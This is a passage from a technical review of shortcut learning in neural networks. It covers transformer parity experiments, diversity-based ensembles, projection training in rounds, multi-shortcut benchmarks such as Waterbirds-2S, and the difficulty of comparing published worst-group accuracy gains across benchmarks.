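In July 2026, two researchers reported that balancing the data made the true rule harder for small transformers to find, even though balancing removes the shortcut's advantage. Each input was a sequence of five integers from 0 to 19, and the label was the parity of their sum (whether it was even or odd). The shortcut was the parity of the largest integer. For example, 3, 8, 15, 2 and 6 add up to 34, which is even, but the largest number is odd, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

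They varied the shortcut's reliability (the share of training examples on which it was right) and trained each network 30 times from different starting weights. A run counted as a success if the network ever reached 100% accuracy on new sequences where the shortcut was always wrong. The networks had one or two layers, each with one or two attention heads, which are components that select which positions in the sequence to take information from.

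| Successful runs (%), by reliability of the shortcut | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Two layers, one head | 10 | 27 | 53 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 43 | 77 |

The two-layer networks did better when the shortcut was more reliable, while the simplest network did worse. At 90% reliability, nearly every network learned the shortcut first, with almost perfect accuracy on examples where the shortcut was right and almost zero where it was wrong. One-layer networks usually kept relying on the shortcut for all 15,000 passes through the data. Many two-layer networks later learned the true rule, some after a few hundred passes and others after more than 10,000.

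The researchers attribute this to shortcut saturation. Once a network classifies the agreeing examples confidently, their gradients almost vanish. The conflicting examples still have large losses, so they dominate training and push the network towards the true rule. A second layer lets the network learn that rule while the first still computes the shortcut. At 50% reliability, the shortcut never fits the data well enough for this process to begin.

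This is the reverse of the usual account of gradient starvation. Either can happen, depending on whether the remaining gradient from conflicting examples is enough for the network to learn the true rule. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a network can also memorise the exceptions, in which case training no longer pushes it to learn the rule.

### What the gradient ratios can establish

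As evidence for saturation, the researchers divided the size of the average gradient on conflicting examples by its size on agreeing examples. In the two-layer, two-head network, the ratio was 0.99 at 50% reliability and 16.8 at 90%. One-layer networks at 90% had ratios of 8.8 with one head and 10.6 with two.

A ratio of about 9 is what one would expect even from a network that has stopped learning. Let $g_a$ and $g_c$ be the average gradients on agreeing and conflicting examples, and $r$ the reliability of the shortcut. Training comes to rest when the two contributions cancel:

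$$r\,g_a + (1-r)\,g_c = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\lVert g_c\rVert}{\lVert g_a\rVert} = \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

At $r = 0.9$ this is 9. Each conflicting example has a larger gradient, but there are only a ninth as many conflicting examples as agreeing ones. So in the one-layer networks, the two groups contributed about equally to the gradient. In the network with two layers and two heads, the conflicting examples together contributed nearly twice as much as the agreeing ones.

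That difference fits the proposed mechanism, but the ratio does not clearly separate success from failure. In networks with two layers and one head, the median ratio was 12.1, and 53% succeeded. In networks with one layer and two heads, the median ratio was only slightly lower, at 10.6, but 3% succeeded. The researchers suggest that learning the true rule may raise the ratio further, in which case a high ratio would be partly a result of success.

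They also measured the gradients on held-out sequences rather than the training examples. A network that had memorised its conflicting training examples would get almost no gradient from them during training, but new conflicting sequences would still produce a large one. Measuring gradients on both sets would show whether the conflicting examples were driving the change.

### A shortcut that is part of the true rule

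At 50% reliability, the shortcut contains no information about the label. A network that fails there has failed to learn parity, so its failure is not evidence that balanced data encourage a shortcut. In an easier version with integers from 0 to 10, the network with two layers and two heads succeeded in all ten runs at every reliability, including 50%, so balanced data did not prevent it from learning parity when the task was easy enough.

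Parity is hard for neural networks because even four of the five numbers give almost no information about the answer. The shortcut changes this, mostly for reasons unrelated to saturation. If we write even as +1 and odd as −1, the parity of a sum is the product of the parities of its parts. The label is therefore $y = mq$, where $m$ is the parity of the largest number and $q$ is the parity of the sum of the other four. The shortcut is right exactly when $q = +1$. In the example above, the other four numbers add up to 19, so $q = -1$ and the shortcut fails.

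When the shortcut has reliability $r$, the average of $q$ is $2r-1$, and the label splits into two parts:

$$y = (2r-1)\,m + m\,\big(q-(2r-1)\big).$$

The first part depends only on the largest number. It is zero at $r = 0.5$ and $0.8m$ at $r = 0.9$. A network that learns this shortcut has therefore learned one of the two factors of the true rule.

The researchers' measurements support this reading. They scored how well the output of the attention heads distinguished odd numbers from even ones, on a scale with a maximum of 0.87. In the network with two layers and two heads, the score when the heads focused most strongly on the largest number was 0.80 at 90% reliability and 0.29 at 50%. To use the shortcut, a network has to learn to tell odd from even, a skill it also needs for the sum.

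Earlier theory shows how much such a first step can help. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studied the parity of $k$ out of $d$ inputs, each +1 or −1. If every input has an average of $\mu$, its correlation with the label is $\mu^{k-1}$ if it belongs to the parity and $\mu^{k+1}$ if it does not. For $k = 5$, both correlations are zero at $\mu = 0$, but they are 0.063 and 0.016 at $\mu = 0.5$, so gradient descent can identify the relevant inputs. When such biased examples were rare, a network that trained on them first needed about $d$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. If the examples came in random order instead, no network of similar size trained with noisy gradient descent could learn the parity in fewer than about $d^2$ steps.

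*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) describes this as turning a parity into a staircase function. The comparison with the transformer experiment is imperfect because only the combined parity of the other four numbers is biased in that experiment, so the network gets a first step but still has to learn the rest at once. Biased data alone may also not be enough. In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023), fully connected networks fitted biased examples perfectly but still made errors on unbiased ones.

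The saturation account fits less well with a variant in which the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by three, and the shortcut was the first number's remainder. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The network with two layers and two heads never succeeded when the shortcut's reliability was 33%, but it succeeded in 93% of runs at 15% and 90% at 50%. The shortcut could not fit most of the examples in either successful case. At 15%, a network that knew only the first number could usually rule out one answer but would still have to guess between the other two, so the agreeing and conflicting examples would both keep substantial gradients. The first number contains information about the answer at both 15% and 50%, but not at 33%.

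In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the shortcuts that slowed the learning of a parity used inputs that were not part of the true rule. In all four versions of the transformer task, however, the shortcut came from a number that was also in the sum. A better test of saturation would add a sixth number, leave it out of the sum, and make its parity match the label 90% of the time. If the true rule still became easier to learn, the shortcut could not have helped by supplying part of that rule.

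The result therefore doesn't count against balanced warm-up on photographs, where learning the background is not a step towards recognising a bird. The experiments did not include group DRO or any method that balances data by discarding examples. A second layer did not always help. When the label was the remainder after dividing by three and the shortcut came from the largest number, the simplest one-layer network succeeded in 50% of runs at 50% reliability, and no two-layer network exceeded 27% at any reliability.

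The success rates also overstate how often training ended with a network that used the true rule, because a run counted as a success if it scored perfectly at any logged point. With a stronger penalty on large weights, the network with two layers and two heads succeeded in 21 of 30 runs at 90% reliability. In 15 of those runs it later fell back to nearly the shortcut's performance, so only 6 of the 30 produced a stable solution. Saving the network at its best point would avoid this decline, but recognising that point requires examples on which the shortcut is known to fail.

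## Training in rounds that exclude what was already learned

Reweighting or discarding examples can't help on MNIST-CIFAR, because no training example conflicts with the digit. Other methods let some models learn the digit and train others on the same data, with a constraint that keeps each model from relying on features the others use. The constraint is essential because models with different random starting weights all learn the same simple feature, as Shah and colleagues found. The feature sieve does something similar within a single network.

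### A penalty on similar gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained up to 96 small classifiers in parallel. To compare what two classifiers rely on, they used input gradients, which measure how much a classifier's top score would change with a small change in each input value. A classifier that uses the digit has large gradients at the digit's pixels and small ones elsewhere. The training loss is

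$$\sum_i L(g_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \nabla g_i(h_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h_k),$$

where $L(g_i)$ is the ordinary loss of classifier $g_i$, $h_k$ is the $k$-th training input and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The dot product is large when two classifiers respond to the same pixels in the same way, and close to zero when they respond to different ones.

Comparing gradients is sensible because the classifiers must all give the right answer at the training points. They can differ only in how their predictions change away from those points, which the gradient describes. Pushing the weights apart would work less well, since two networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

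Teney and colleagues expected training for diversity to produce more complex models, because ordinary training already finds the simplest solution and any other solution has to be more complex. But a more complex model could still be useless, for example if it relied on an odd corner of the same digit that the simplest model uses.

They tested the method on collages of four small images, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. In each of four test sets, only one image in the collage still predicted the label, and guessing would score 50%.

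| Accuracy (%) of the best model on each test set | Digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Objects (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with only that block informative | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| 32 models, no penalty | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 32 models with the penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
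| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |

All 32 models trained without the penalty used only the digit, and spectral decoupling did not change that. With the penalty, each of the other blocks was learned by some of the models. Most models did well on only one test set, so the results in each row of the table usually come from four different models.

The blocks measured only 8 by 8 pixels. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, reimplemented the method and got similar results on the original collages. When they doubled the width and height of the images, 16 models trained with the penalty again performed at chance on everything except the digits. They suspect that the penalty is sensitive to the number of input dimensions. With four times as many pixels, two models probably have many more ways to satisfy the penalty while relying on the same digit.

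### What the BAR figures measure

For the photographs of actions in BAR, Teney and colleagues trained 64 classifiers on features from a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50.

| Accuracy on BAR (%) | Average single model | All 64 combined | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Spectral decoupling | 64.3 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| Diversity penalty | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |

Tiwari and Shenoy list 67.1% as the method's result with out-of-distribution validation data and 64.4% as its result without. In the original table, however, 67.1% is the accuracy of the model that did best on the test set, so no way of choosing one model from the collection could beat it. The 64.4% is the average over the collection, which is the expected accuracy of a model chosen at random. Combining all 64 models requires no choice and gives 66.1%, slightly more than the feature sieve's 65.8% with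 training images for validation, though the sieve used a smaller network.

Diversity may not explain much of the gain. Spectral decoupling, which doesn't encourage models to differ from one another, comes within 0.1 points of the diversity penalty on both the average and the best model. The penalty also improved the average model as much as the best one, whereas a method that only spread the models out should produce worse models as well as better ones. Teney and colleagues' explanation is that models can only become more complex, and that the more complex models happen to be better on BAR. They stress that this won't hold for every dataset.

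The penalty is also less specific here than on the collages. The ResNet averages its features over all positions in the image before passing them to the classifiers, so the penalty can push models towards different kinds of feature but not towards different parts of the image.

Choosing the best of 64 models by test accuracy could just pick a lucky one. To check this, Teney and colleagues trained models on cartoons, photographs and sketches, chose the one that did best on art paintings, and then tested it on a different dataset. It scored 79.7 at detecting horses and people, against 74.6 for the best model trained without the penalty, so at least in that case the chosen model's advantage held on new data.

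### Blocking the directions that earlier rounds used

Teney and colleagues first tried training the models one after another, but gave up because each new model differed only marginally from the last, for example by using another pixel of the same digit. Even a very long series never produced a model that used the other blocks. In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) got further with successive rounds by blocking whole patterns of input.

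Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$, and any matrix splits into a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each part measures how strongly the input resembles a pattern $v_i$, multiplies the result by a number $\sigma_i$, and outputs a pattern $u_i$ scaled by that product. The patterns are the matrix's singular vectors, and the numbers are its singular values. The parts with the largest singular values influence the layer's output most.

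Yunis assumes that these top parts hold the simple features. In networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language, the largest singular values grew fastest during training. Deleting the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last hardly changed performance. This is good evidence that the top parts matter most, but it doesn't show that they are simple. Yunis could check their simplicity more directly on MNIST-CIFAR. After ordinary training, the top two input patterns in the first layer were digit detectors, with little signal in the half that covers the photograph.

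The method works as follows.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way until it converges.
2. From each weight matrix except the last, take the three input patterns with the largest singular values and add them to a list $V$.
3. Start again from new random weights, on the same data. At every step, remove the part of the gradient that lies along the listed patterns, $\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W\,(I - VV^\top)$, and do the same to the weights themselves.
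4. When the network has converged, go back to step 2. Yunis ran up to 50 rounds.

The projection makes $WV = 0$, so the layer no longer responds to any part of its input that lies along a blocked pattern. Fifty rounds block 150 patterns, which is more than half of what a hidden layer with 256 units can represent.

Morwani and colleagues had already tried a simpler version with networks of one hidden layer. They removed from the input the directions that the first network relied on, trained a second network on what was left, and averaged the two networks' outputs. The combined model was much more robust to random noise in the images, but that is a different test from one where a shortcut stops working.

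### What the later rounds learned

Yunis used a small fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR. To measure how much it relied on the digit and the photograph, Yunis replaced each in turn with one from the other class, leaving the rest of the image and the label unchanged. A network that uses only the digit gets every image wrong when the digit is swapped. In the first rounds, swapping the digit caused close to 100% error, and swapping the photograph had no effect. In late rounds, swapping the photograph caused more than 60% error and swapping the digit less than 50%, so the late networks relied more on the photograph. The procedure used no information about which half to prefer, whereas the sieve's settings on this dataset came from validation images with scrambled digits.

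The patterns in the first layer suggest why this took so many rounds. The first networks detected whole digits, later ones detected finer and finer curves within the digits, and the photograph began to matter only once little of the digit was left. Teney and colleagues' sequential version failed for a similar reason. Although every round fitted the training data almost perfectly, errors on new, intact images increased because the late networks had lost the easy feature and detected the hard one poorly.

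How well features could be decoded from the networks changed much less than how much the networks used them. Yunis combined the middle layers of five networks and trained a linear classifier on them to tell cars from trucks. It reached 65.1% (±0.5 points) with networks from early rounds and 69.3% (±3.9 points) with networks from late ones. Yunis calls the difference significant, but it is barely larger than the uncertainty in the second figure, and there is no score for untrained networks. There may also have been little room to improve, because fully connected networks are poor at recognising photographs. The one that Teney and colleagues used reached only 68.7% on its CIFAR block when nothing else was informative, although those images were smaller. The swap test is better evidence that the method worked.

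Blocking input patterns was also necessary to learn the photograph. When Yunis instead treated each matrix as one long list of numbers and projected away from earlier lists, the networks never learned it. Blocking three input patterns removes 768 of the 65,536 dimensions of a 256-by-256 matrix, while blocking three lists removes only three, a restriction that training can easily get around. Muon, a recent optimiser that gives more weight to the less prominent parts of each gradient, did not help either.

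### Larger image networks

The projection stopped helping when Yunis switched to ResNet-18 networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ten networks on ten ImageNet classes, then trained a linear classifier on each ensemble's combined features to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-100 into 100 classes.

| | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1 |
| Ensemble of independently trained networks | 29.8 |
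| Ensemble trained with projection | 30.4 |
| Ensemble trained with a penalty on similar representations | 35.7 |

Projection's 0.6-point lead over independent training is about as large as the margins of error. Yunis also found the two kinds of ensemble about equally diverse in their members' internal representations.

Yunis's explanation is that blocking a pattern doesn't block the information it carries. Suppose one hidden unit detects wheels and the next layer reads it. If projection prevents the layer from reading that unit, another unit can detect wheels in the next round, and the layer can read that one instead. The new pattern is at right angles to the old one but carries the same information. Pixels can't substitute for one another in this way, which may be why the method worked on MNIST-CIFAR, where the first layer reads the pixels directly.

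A better penalty should therefore ignore which unit does what. For a batch of images, let each row of $X$ hold one image's activity in some layer, after subtracting the average. The table $XX^\top$ then records how similarly the network treats each pair of images, and it stays the same if the units change places. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the tables of two networks:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert\;\lVert YY^\top\rVert},$$

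where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds them up. (The thesis prints a numerator that would depend on the order of the units, presumably by mistake.) CKA is 1 if the two networks group the images in the same way. Each new network trains to classify its images and to have a low CKA with an earlier network, drawn at random for each batch.

This raised accuracy from 29.8% to 35.7%, far more than the margin of error, although Yunis reports the best of many settings. The result shows that the ten networks together extract more usable information from the same images. Because the experiment contains no planted shortcut and the final classifier is given labelled examples of the new task, it doesn't show whether any of the networks would avoid a misleading feature.

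### No gain in language models

Yunis then trained ensembles of six small transformers on BabiStories, a collection of simple stories, and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. The score is the cross-entropy of the averaged predictions, and lower is better.

| Ensemble | Cross-entropy on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Independently trained | 7.68 |
| Penalty on similar representations, five versions | 7.69 to 7.72 |
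| Penalty on similar predictions, three versions | 7.66 to 7.69 |
| More weight on words an earlier model got wrong, two versions | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| More weight on words an earlier model was unsure of, two versions | 7.65 |

None of these differs significantly from independent training, with margins of 0.01 to 0.05. Giving the members unequal weights in the average didn't help either. The thesis reports no language results for the projection method. Independently trained ensembles beat a single larger model on Wikipedia, as they had on images.

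The penalty on representations failed. It made the representations less similar, as intended, but the gradients of the prediction loss remained as similar as before. The models apparently satisfied the penalty without predicting anything differently. In the image networks, both kinds of similarity had fallen. Yunis suggests that predicting words takes up much more of a model's capacity, which leaves less room for an alternative solution.

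Penalties on the predictions themselves avoid this problem, but they reward a model for disagreeing even when the earlier model was right. Giving more weight to difficult words avoids that, but Yunis suspects that it leads back to the same solution, because difficult examples already largely determine what a model learns.

The test may also have been too hard to reveal a small benefit. A cross-entropy of 7.68 means the models were about as uncertain as if choosing among 2,200 equally likely words or word fragments. Results from models that predict Wikipedia this badly are weak evidence about larger language models.

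### Which model to use

Even when a diverse set includes a good model, the training data can't identify it, because all the models fit that data. The labels in BAR, for instance, would fit a task about places just as well as a task about actions. Teney and colleagues argue that any method needs some extra information to do well out of distribution. Their method needs it only after training, when a small amount may be enough.

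Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with two output heads. Both fit the training labels, and a penalty makes their predictions statistically independent on unlabelled images from the target distribution. Rewarding opposite predictions wouldn't ensure that the heads learn different features, since a head can always use the same feature and give the opposite answer. The user then labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets more of them right. On MNIST-CIFAR, one label was enough to find the better head, which scored over 75%.

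Labels chosen at random are less efficient, but their number grows slowly with the size of the set. If the best of $N$ models leads the next by $\Delta$ in accuracy, then

$$m = \frac{2\log(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels are enough to find it with probability $1-\delta$. For a lead of 20 points and 95% certainty, that is about 220 labels for two models and 390 for 64.

Lee and colleagues also compared their method, DivDis, with last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and CelebA, after removing every conflicting example from the training sets. DivDis did better with four labelled target images than last-layer retraining did with 128. However, DivDis also had many unlabelled target images, including the combinations missing from the training sets, and last-layer retraining usually uses more than 128 labels. On Waterbirds, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group with 16 labels.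 Their version of Teney and colleagues' method scored 33.4%, but it used only two models instead of dozens.

DivDis produced a smaller gain when the shortcut occurred naturally in the data. In chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung but no chest drain, it raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737.

A person can also choose between the two heads by inspecting them, which requires no labels from the target distribution. On MNIST-CIFAR, heat maps highlighted the digit for one head and the photograph for the other, so anyone who knew the task could choose after seeing a single training image. Choosing would be much harder if the features were in the same place, such as the shape and colour of a digit.

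The user can also combine all the models instead of choosing one, as in the 66.1% result on BAR. In a test across four visual styles, however, Teney and colleagues' combined models averaged 82.5%, slightly less than the 82.9% of a model picked at random. *Moose* (2026) describes a more modest use of averaging in systems that join a neural network to logical rules. A method called BEARS trains each of five networks to take a different shortcut from the earlier ones, then averages their predictions, which spreads the probability over their different answers. If one model assigns nearly all its probability to a car and another to a truck, the average correctly shows that the answer is uncertain, but not which one is right.

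All of these replies assume that the set contains a good model. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, proved that diversity alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the right label for each of two test images is A. Three models that answer AB, BA and BB are as diverse as possible, since no two agree on more than one image, yet none gets more than one right. The same can happen with $2n-1$ models and $n$ test images, so there can be more models than test images and still none that does better than guessing.

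A set is useful in practice because each model is also biased towards plausible solutions, a bias that comes from the architecture and pretraining. Benoit and colleagues tested DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, with many pretrained networks. Switching from the best network to the second best lowered scores by 10 to 20 points, and training up to five models instead of two didn't recover the loss. With D-BAT, the second-best network scored 57.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds however many models they trained.

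Results also depended on the unlabelled data. D-BAT worked best when the shortcut was always wrong in those data, and DivDis when it was right half the time. On MNIST-CIFAR, performance dropped by up to 30 points when the proportion moved away from the ideal. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed only the unlabelled images. Using one set, D-BAT reached 89.2% with a fully connected network and 56.7% with a ResNet-18, but using the other, it reached 55.4% and 77.0%, respectively.

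## What a gain on a shortcut benchmark measures

Most of the gains in earlier sections are increases in worst-group accuracy on data with one labelled shortcut. Real images often contain several shortcuts, and a network that stops using one may still rely on another. Its benchmark score can therefore rise while its accuracy falls on images where a different shortcut is misleading.

### Two shortcuts in the same photograph

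Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, showed this with Waterbirds-2S, a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts. As in the original, the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. The second shortcut is a faint watermark, whose presence or absence matches the bird in 90% of training images. Alavi sorted the test images into four groups by whether each shortcut matches the bird. A pretrained ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 98.9% on images with the same mix of groups as the training data and 66.5% on the worst group, where neither shortcut matches.

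Alavi then edited the training images so that a shortcut no longer predicted the label, for example by replacing each background with a random one. Removing only the background shortcut raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark misleads fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing only the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but accuracy on images where only the background misleads fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

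The losses occur because one shortcut can compensate for another. In Alavi's linear model, the core feature and each shortcut have a strength $s$, and the network is right when

$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{agreeing}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j > 0,$$

where the sums cover only the shortcuts that still predict the label in training. Suppose the bird has strength 5, the background 4 and the watermark 2. If only the watermark misleads, the total is 5 + 4 − 2 = 7, and removing the background shortcut lowers it to 3. If both mislead, the total rises from −1 to 3. The worst case always improves when a shortcut goes, but images on which that shortcut happened to help become harder.

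Li and colleagues documented this problem in 2023, as Alavi acknowledges, and compared it to the arcade game Whac-a-Mole. They also built UrbanCars, a dataset whose images each combine a city or country car with a background and a second object. The background and the object each match the car's type in 95% of training images, so both match in about 90%, according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026).

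On UrbanCars, Alavi tested Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains one network and then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 71.2%. It closed the accuracy gap caused by unusual backgrounds, but the gap caused by unusual objects widened to 16.4 points.

When a benchmark labels only one shortcut, an improvement can even lower the score. Suppose the Waterbirds-2S test images had labels for the background but not the watermark, and the watermark matched the bird in 90% of them. Accuracy on images with a misleading background would be about 89.4% after ordinary training (90% of 91.9 plus 10% of 66.5) and 86.2% after removing the watermark shortcut. The score would fall by three points, although accuracy on the hardest images, where both the background and the watermark are misleading, would rise by 19 points.

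*MiMu* (2025) reports that adding a shortcut can also improve a score. On ImageNet-9, a model trained with only a background shortcut performed worst, and one trained with only a watermark shortcut performed better. A model trained with both performed between the two, apparently because it relied less on the background than the first model did.

The gain on Waterbirds-2S also depends on accurate edits. In practice, a generative model would make the edits and another model would check that they had preserved the bird. To simulate a slightly unreliable check, Alavi put a bird of the other class into 5% of the training images and kept the original labels. With only the background shortcut removed, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, lower than with ordinary training.

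So few errors do so much damage partly because waterbirds are rare. With 5% bad edits, the bird still matches the label more often than the watermark does (95% against 90%). But only about 21% of the birds are waterbirds, so the network also has a reason to guess "landbird". In the linear model, the evidence adds up as log-odds, and for a waterbird with a misleading watermark the total is

$$\log\frac{0.95}{0.05} - \log\frac{0.90}{0.10} - \log\frac{0.79}{0.21} \approx 2.94 - 2.20 - 1.32 = -0.58.$$

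The total is negative, so the model answers "landbird". By this calculation, the network can tolerate at most 3% bad edits while the watermark still predicts the label, and at most 21% once both shortcuts are gone. These limits match the results, but Alavi had first predicted 10% and 50%, and took the class sizes into account only after the experiment contradicted those figures.

Similar gains can also come from different changes in the network. On Waterbirds-2S, refitting only the last layer on edited images gave 95.7%, so the pretrained network already had most of the features it needed. Alavi also trained a ResNet-18 from random weights to tell cats from dogs in photographs with four added shortcuts. Ordinary training scored 99.2% on the usual mix and 0% on the worst group. Training the whole network on images with all four shortcuts removed raised the worst-group score to 70.9%, but refitting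 only the last layer of the ordinarily trained network raised it to just 19.0%. The ordinarily trained network had not learned to represent the animals well, so this gain required new features.

### Why published gains are hard to compare

Published scores for the same method on the same dataset often differ by more than the gains papers report. For group DRO on Waterbirds, Deng and colleagues list 86.7% and Kirichenko and colleagues 91.4%. Alavi got 86.3%, and Barbalau's baseline was 78.6%. Scores for ordinary training vary even more, from 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' original experiments to 81.2% in Fazla and Hashemi's. The gain from a new method that scores 90% could therefore be about 9 points or 30, depending on the baseline.

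Many choices contribute to these differences. Alavi used one optimiser for every method and kept the network from the last pass through the data, while Deng and colleagues kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. Vitry and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for Waterbirds and a ResNet-50 for CelebA. Pretraining may account for part of the feature sieve's lead on ImageNet-A, and using validation images from the test distribution raised its score on BAR by about six points.

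Chance also matters more than the published margins suggest. Vitry and colleagues note that the CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men. If a network classifies 88% of them correctly, the standard error from the choice of test images alone is about 2.4 percentage points. Repeating the training with different random seeds doesn't reveal this error, because every run is tested on the same 180 men. The error partly cancels when two methods are tested on the same images, but a lead of one or two points on this group is still weak evidence.

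*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by the group labels they use, to address one source of unfairness. It separates labels on training data from labels on validation data, and records whether a method uses the validation labels only to choose a model or also to fit one. The table below compares the main methods in this report in a similar way.

| Method | Extra information for training | Extra information for choosing settings or a model | Needs conflicting training examples |
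|---|---|---|---|
| Feature sieve | none | varies; group labels on CelebA | no |
| OccamNets | none | validation images without the shortcut's correlation, on two of three datasets | no |
| DeNetDM | none | unbiased validation images with the shortcut labelled | yes |
| NAS-OoD | domain labels | artificial images from its generator | no |
| Learned activation functions, shortcut test | none | validation images where only the wanted feature is informative | no |
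| Group DRO, progressive data expansion | group labels | group labels | yes |
| JTT | none | group labels | yes |
| Last-layer retraining | group labels on validation images | the same labels | only in the validation images |
| Selecting examples by two scores | none | how much data to keep | yes |
| Diverse sets of models | none, or unlabelled target images | a few target labels, or inspection | no |
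| Alavi's edits | a way to change the shortcut but not the label | a check on the edits | no |

A method that uses no group labels can still depend on detailed information about the shortcuts. Alavi's method used no group labels and reached 94.0% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, ahead of every method that used them. But it could choose from exact edits made for those benchmarks, which contain that information. When a generative model had to make the edits, the scores fell to 80.0% and 72.0%, and only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

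Wang and colleagues also ran the test proposed earlier for telling whether a gain comes from better features or a better last layer. Their method, ProME, splits the training examples into two halves by how closely each example resembles the average of its class, and penalises a network that does better on one half than the other. They trained four variants on Waterbirds, then refitted the last layer of each on the same balanced validation data. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before refitting, but only from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards.

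Leaving out the penalty lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 73.0% before refitting but made no clear difference after it (90.3% with the penalty and 90.7% without). The penalty therefore seems to have changed which features the network used rather than which ones it had. On CivilComments, refitting shrank the spread among the variants from 10.0 points to 0.3.

The final method scored 93.1% on Waterbirds, 0.2 points above the published figure for ordinary training with a refitted last layer. On CivilComments it scored 78.7%, against 72.2% for the next best method. The baselines come from other papers, and Wang and colleagues say the comparison is not controlled. Papers also define the CivilComments groups differently, so the 6.5-point lead is hard to interpret.

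Even last-layer retraining gives inconsistent results when it uses training images. With the features from ProME, a last layer fitted to balanced training images scored 73.8% on Waterbirds, against 92.5% with validation images. Kirichenko and colleagues had got 90.2% from balanced training images with an ordinary network. The reason may again be that the network memorised the 56 images in the smallest training group. On CelebA, where that group has 1,387 images, the scores from training and validation images differed by less than two points.

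### Whether the benchmarks agree

The results of even a perfectly controlled comparison may not hold on another dataset. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) analysed published scores from a comparison of 22 methods. Scores on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with scores on CelebA and negatively with scores on NICO++, a newer dataset related to NICO. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

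Bell and colleagues proposed three requirements for a useful benchmark.

- Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark should rank methods similarly to other benchmarks that are difficult for the same reason.

The last requirement needs a measure of how much of the difficulty comes from the shortcut. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on the small groups, and compared the probabilities that the two gave to the correct labels in the worst group:

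$$K = \log\frac{P(\text{correct labels}\mid\text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{correct labels}\mid\text{ordinary network})}.$$

A high $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. CelebA scored 2.39 and Waterbirds 1.32, but NICO++ scored −0.47, which means reweighting made its worst group slightly harder. The difficulty of NICO++ must come mostly from something other than the shortcut, which may explain why methods rank so differently on it. If the same is true of the original NICO, the feature sieve and NAS-OoD results on it may reflect general image recognition more than resistance to shortcuts.

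Bell and colleagues found that ImageNetBG, a test of reliance on backgrounds, failed all three requirements. Ordinary training did almost equally well on all of its groups, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. MultiNLI failed the third requirement because its agreement with other benchmarks was unrelated to how similar their $K$ was. Waterbirds and Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds that Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds, did best on this requirement. Some of their agreement was inevitable because the two are nearly the same task.

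They recommend calculating $K$ for a new dataset and choosing the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest value. This gave the best or tied-best result on five of eight datasets, but the improvements were mostly small. On Waterbirds, the chosen method scored 86.7%, compared with 84.8% for group DRO, the method with the best average over all benchmarks. Calculating $K$ requires group labels, so this approach can't help when nobody knows what the shortcut is. Several simple methods that reweight or resample the data were among the most consistent across benchmarks.

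In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) used more than a single accuracy figure to compare methods on handwritten digits and two kinds of medical image. In one task, a network had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. Most of the methods divide a network's features into one part for the disease and another for the shortcut, and penalise statistical dependence between them.

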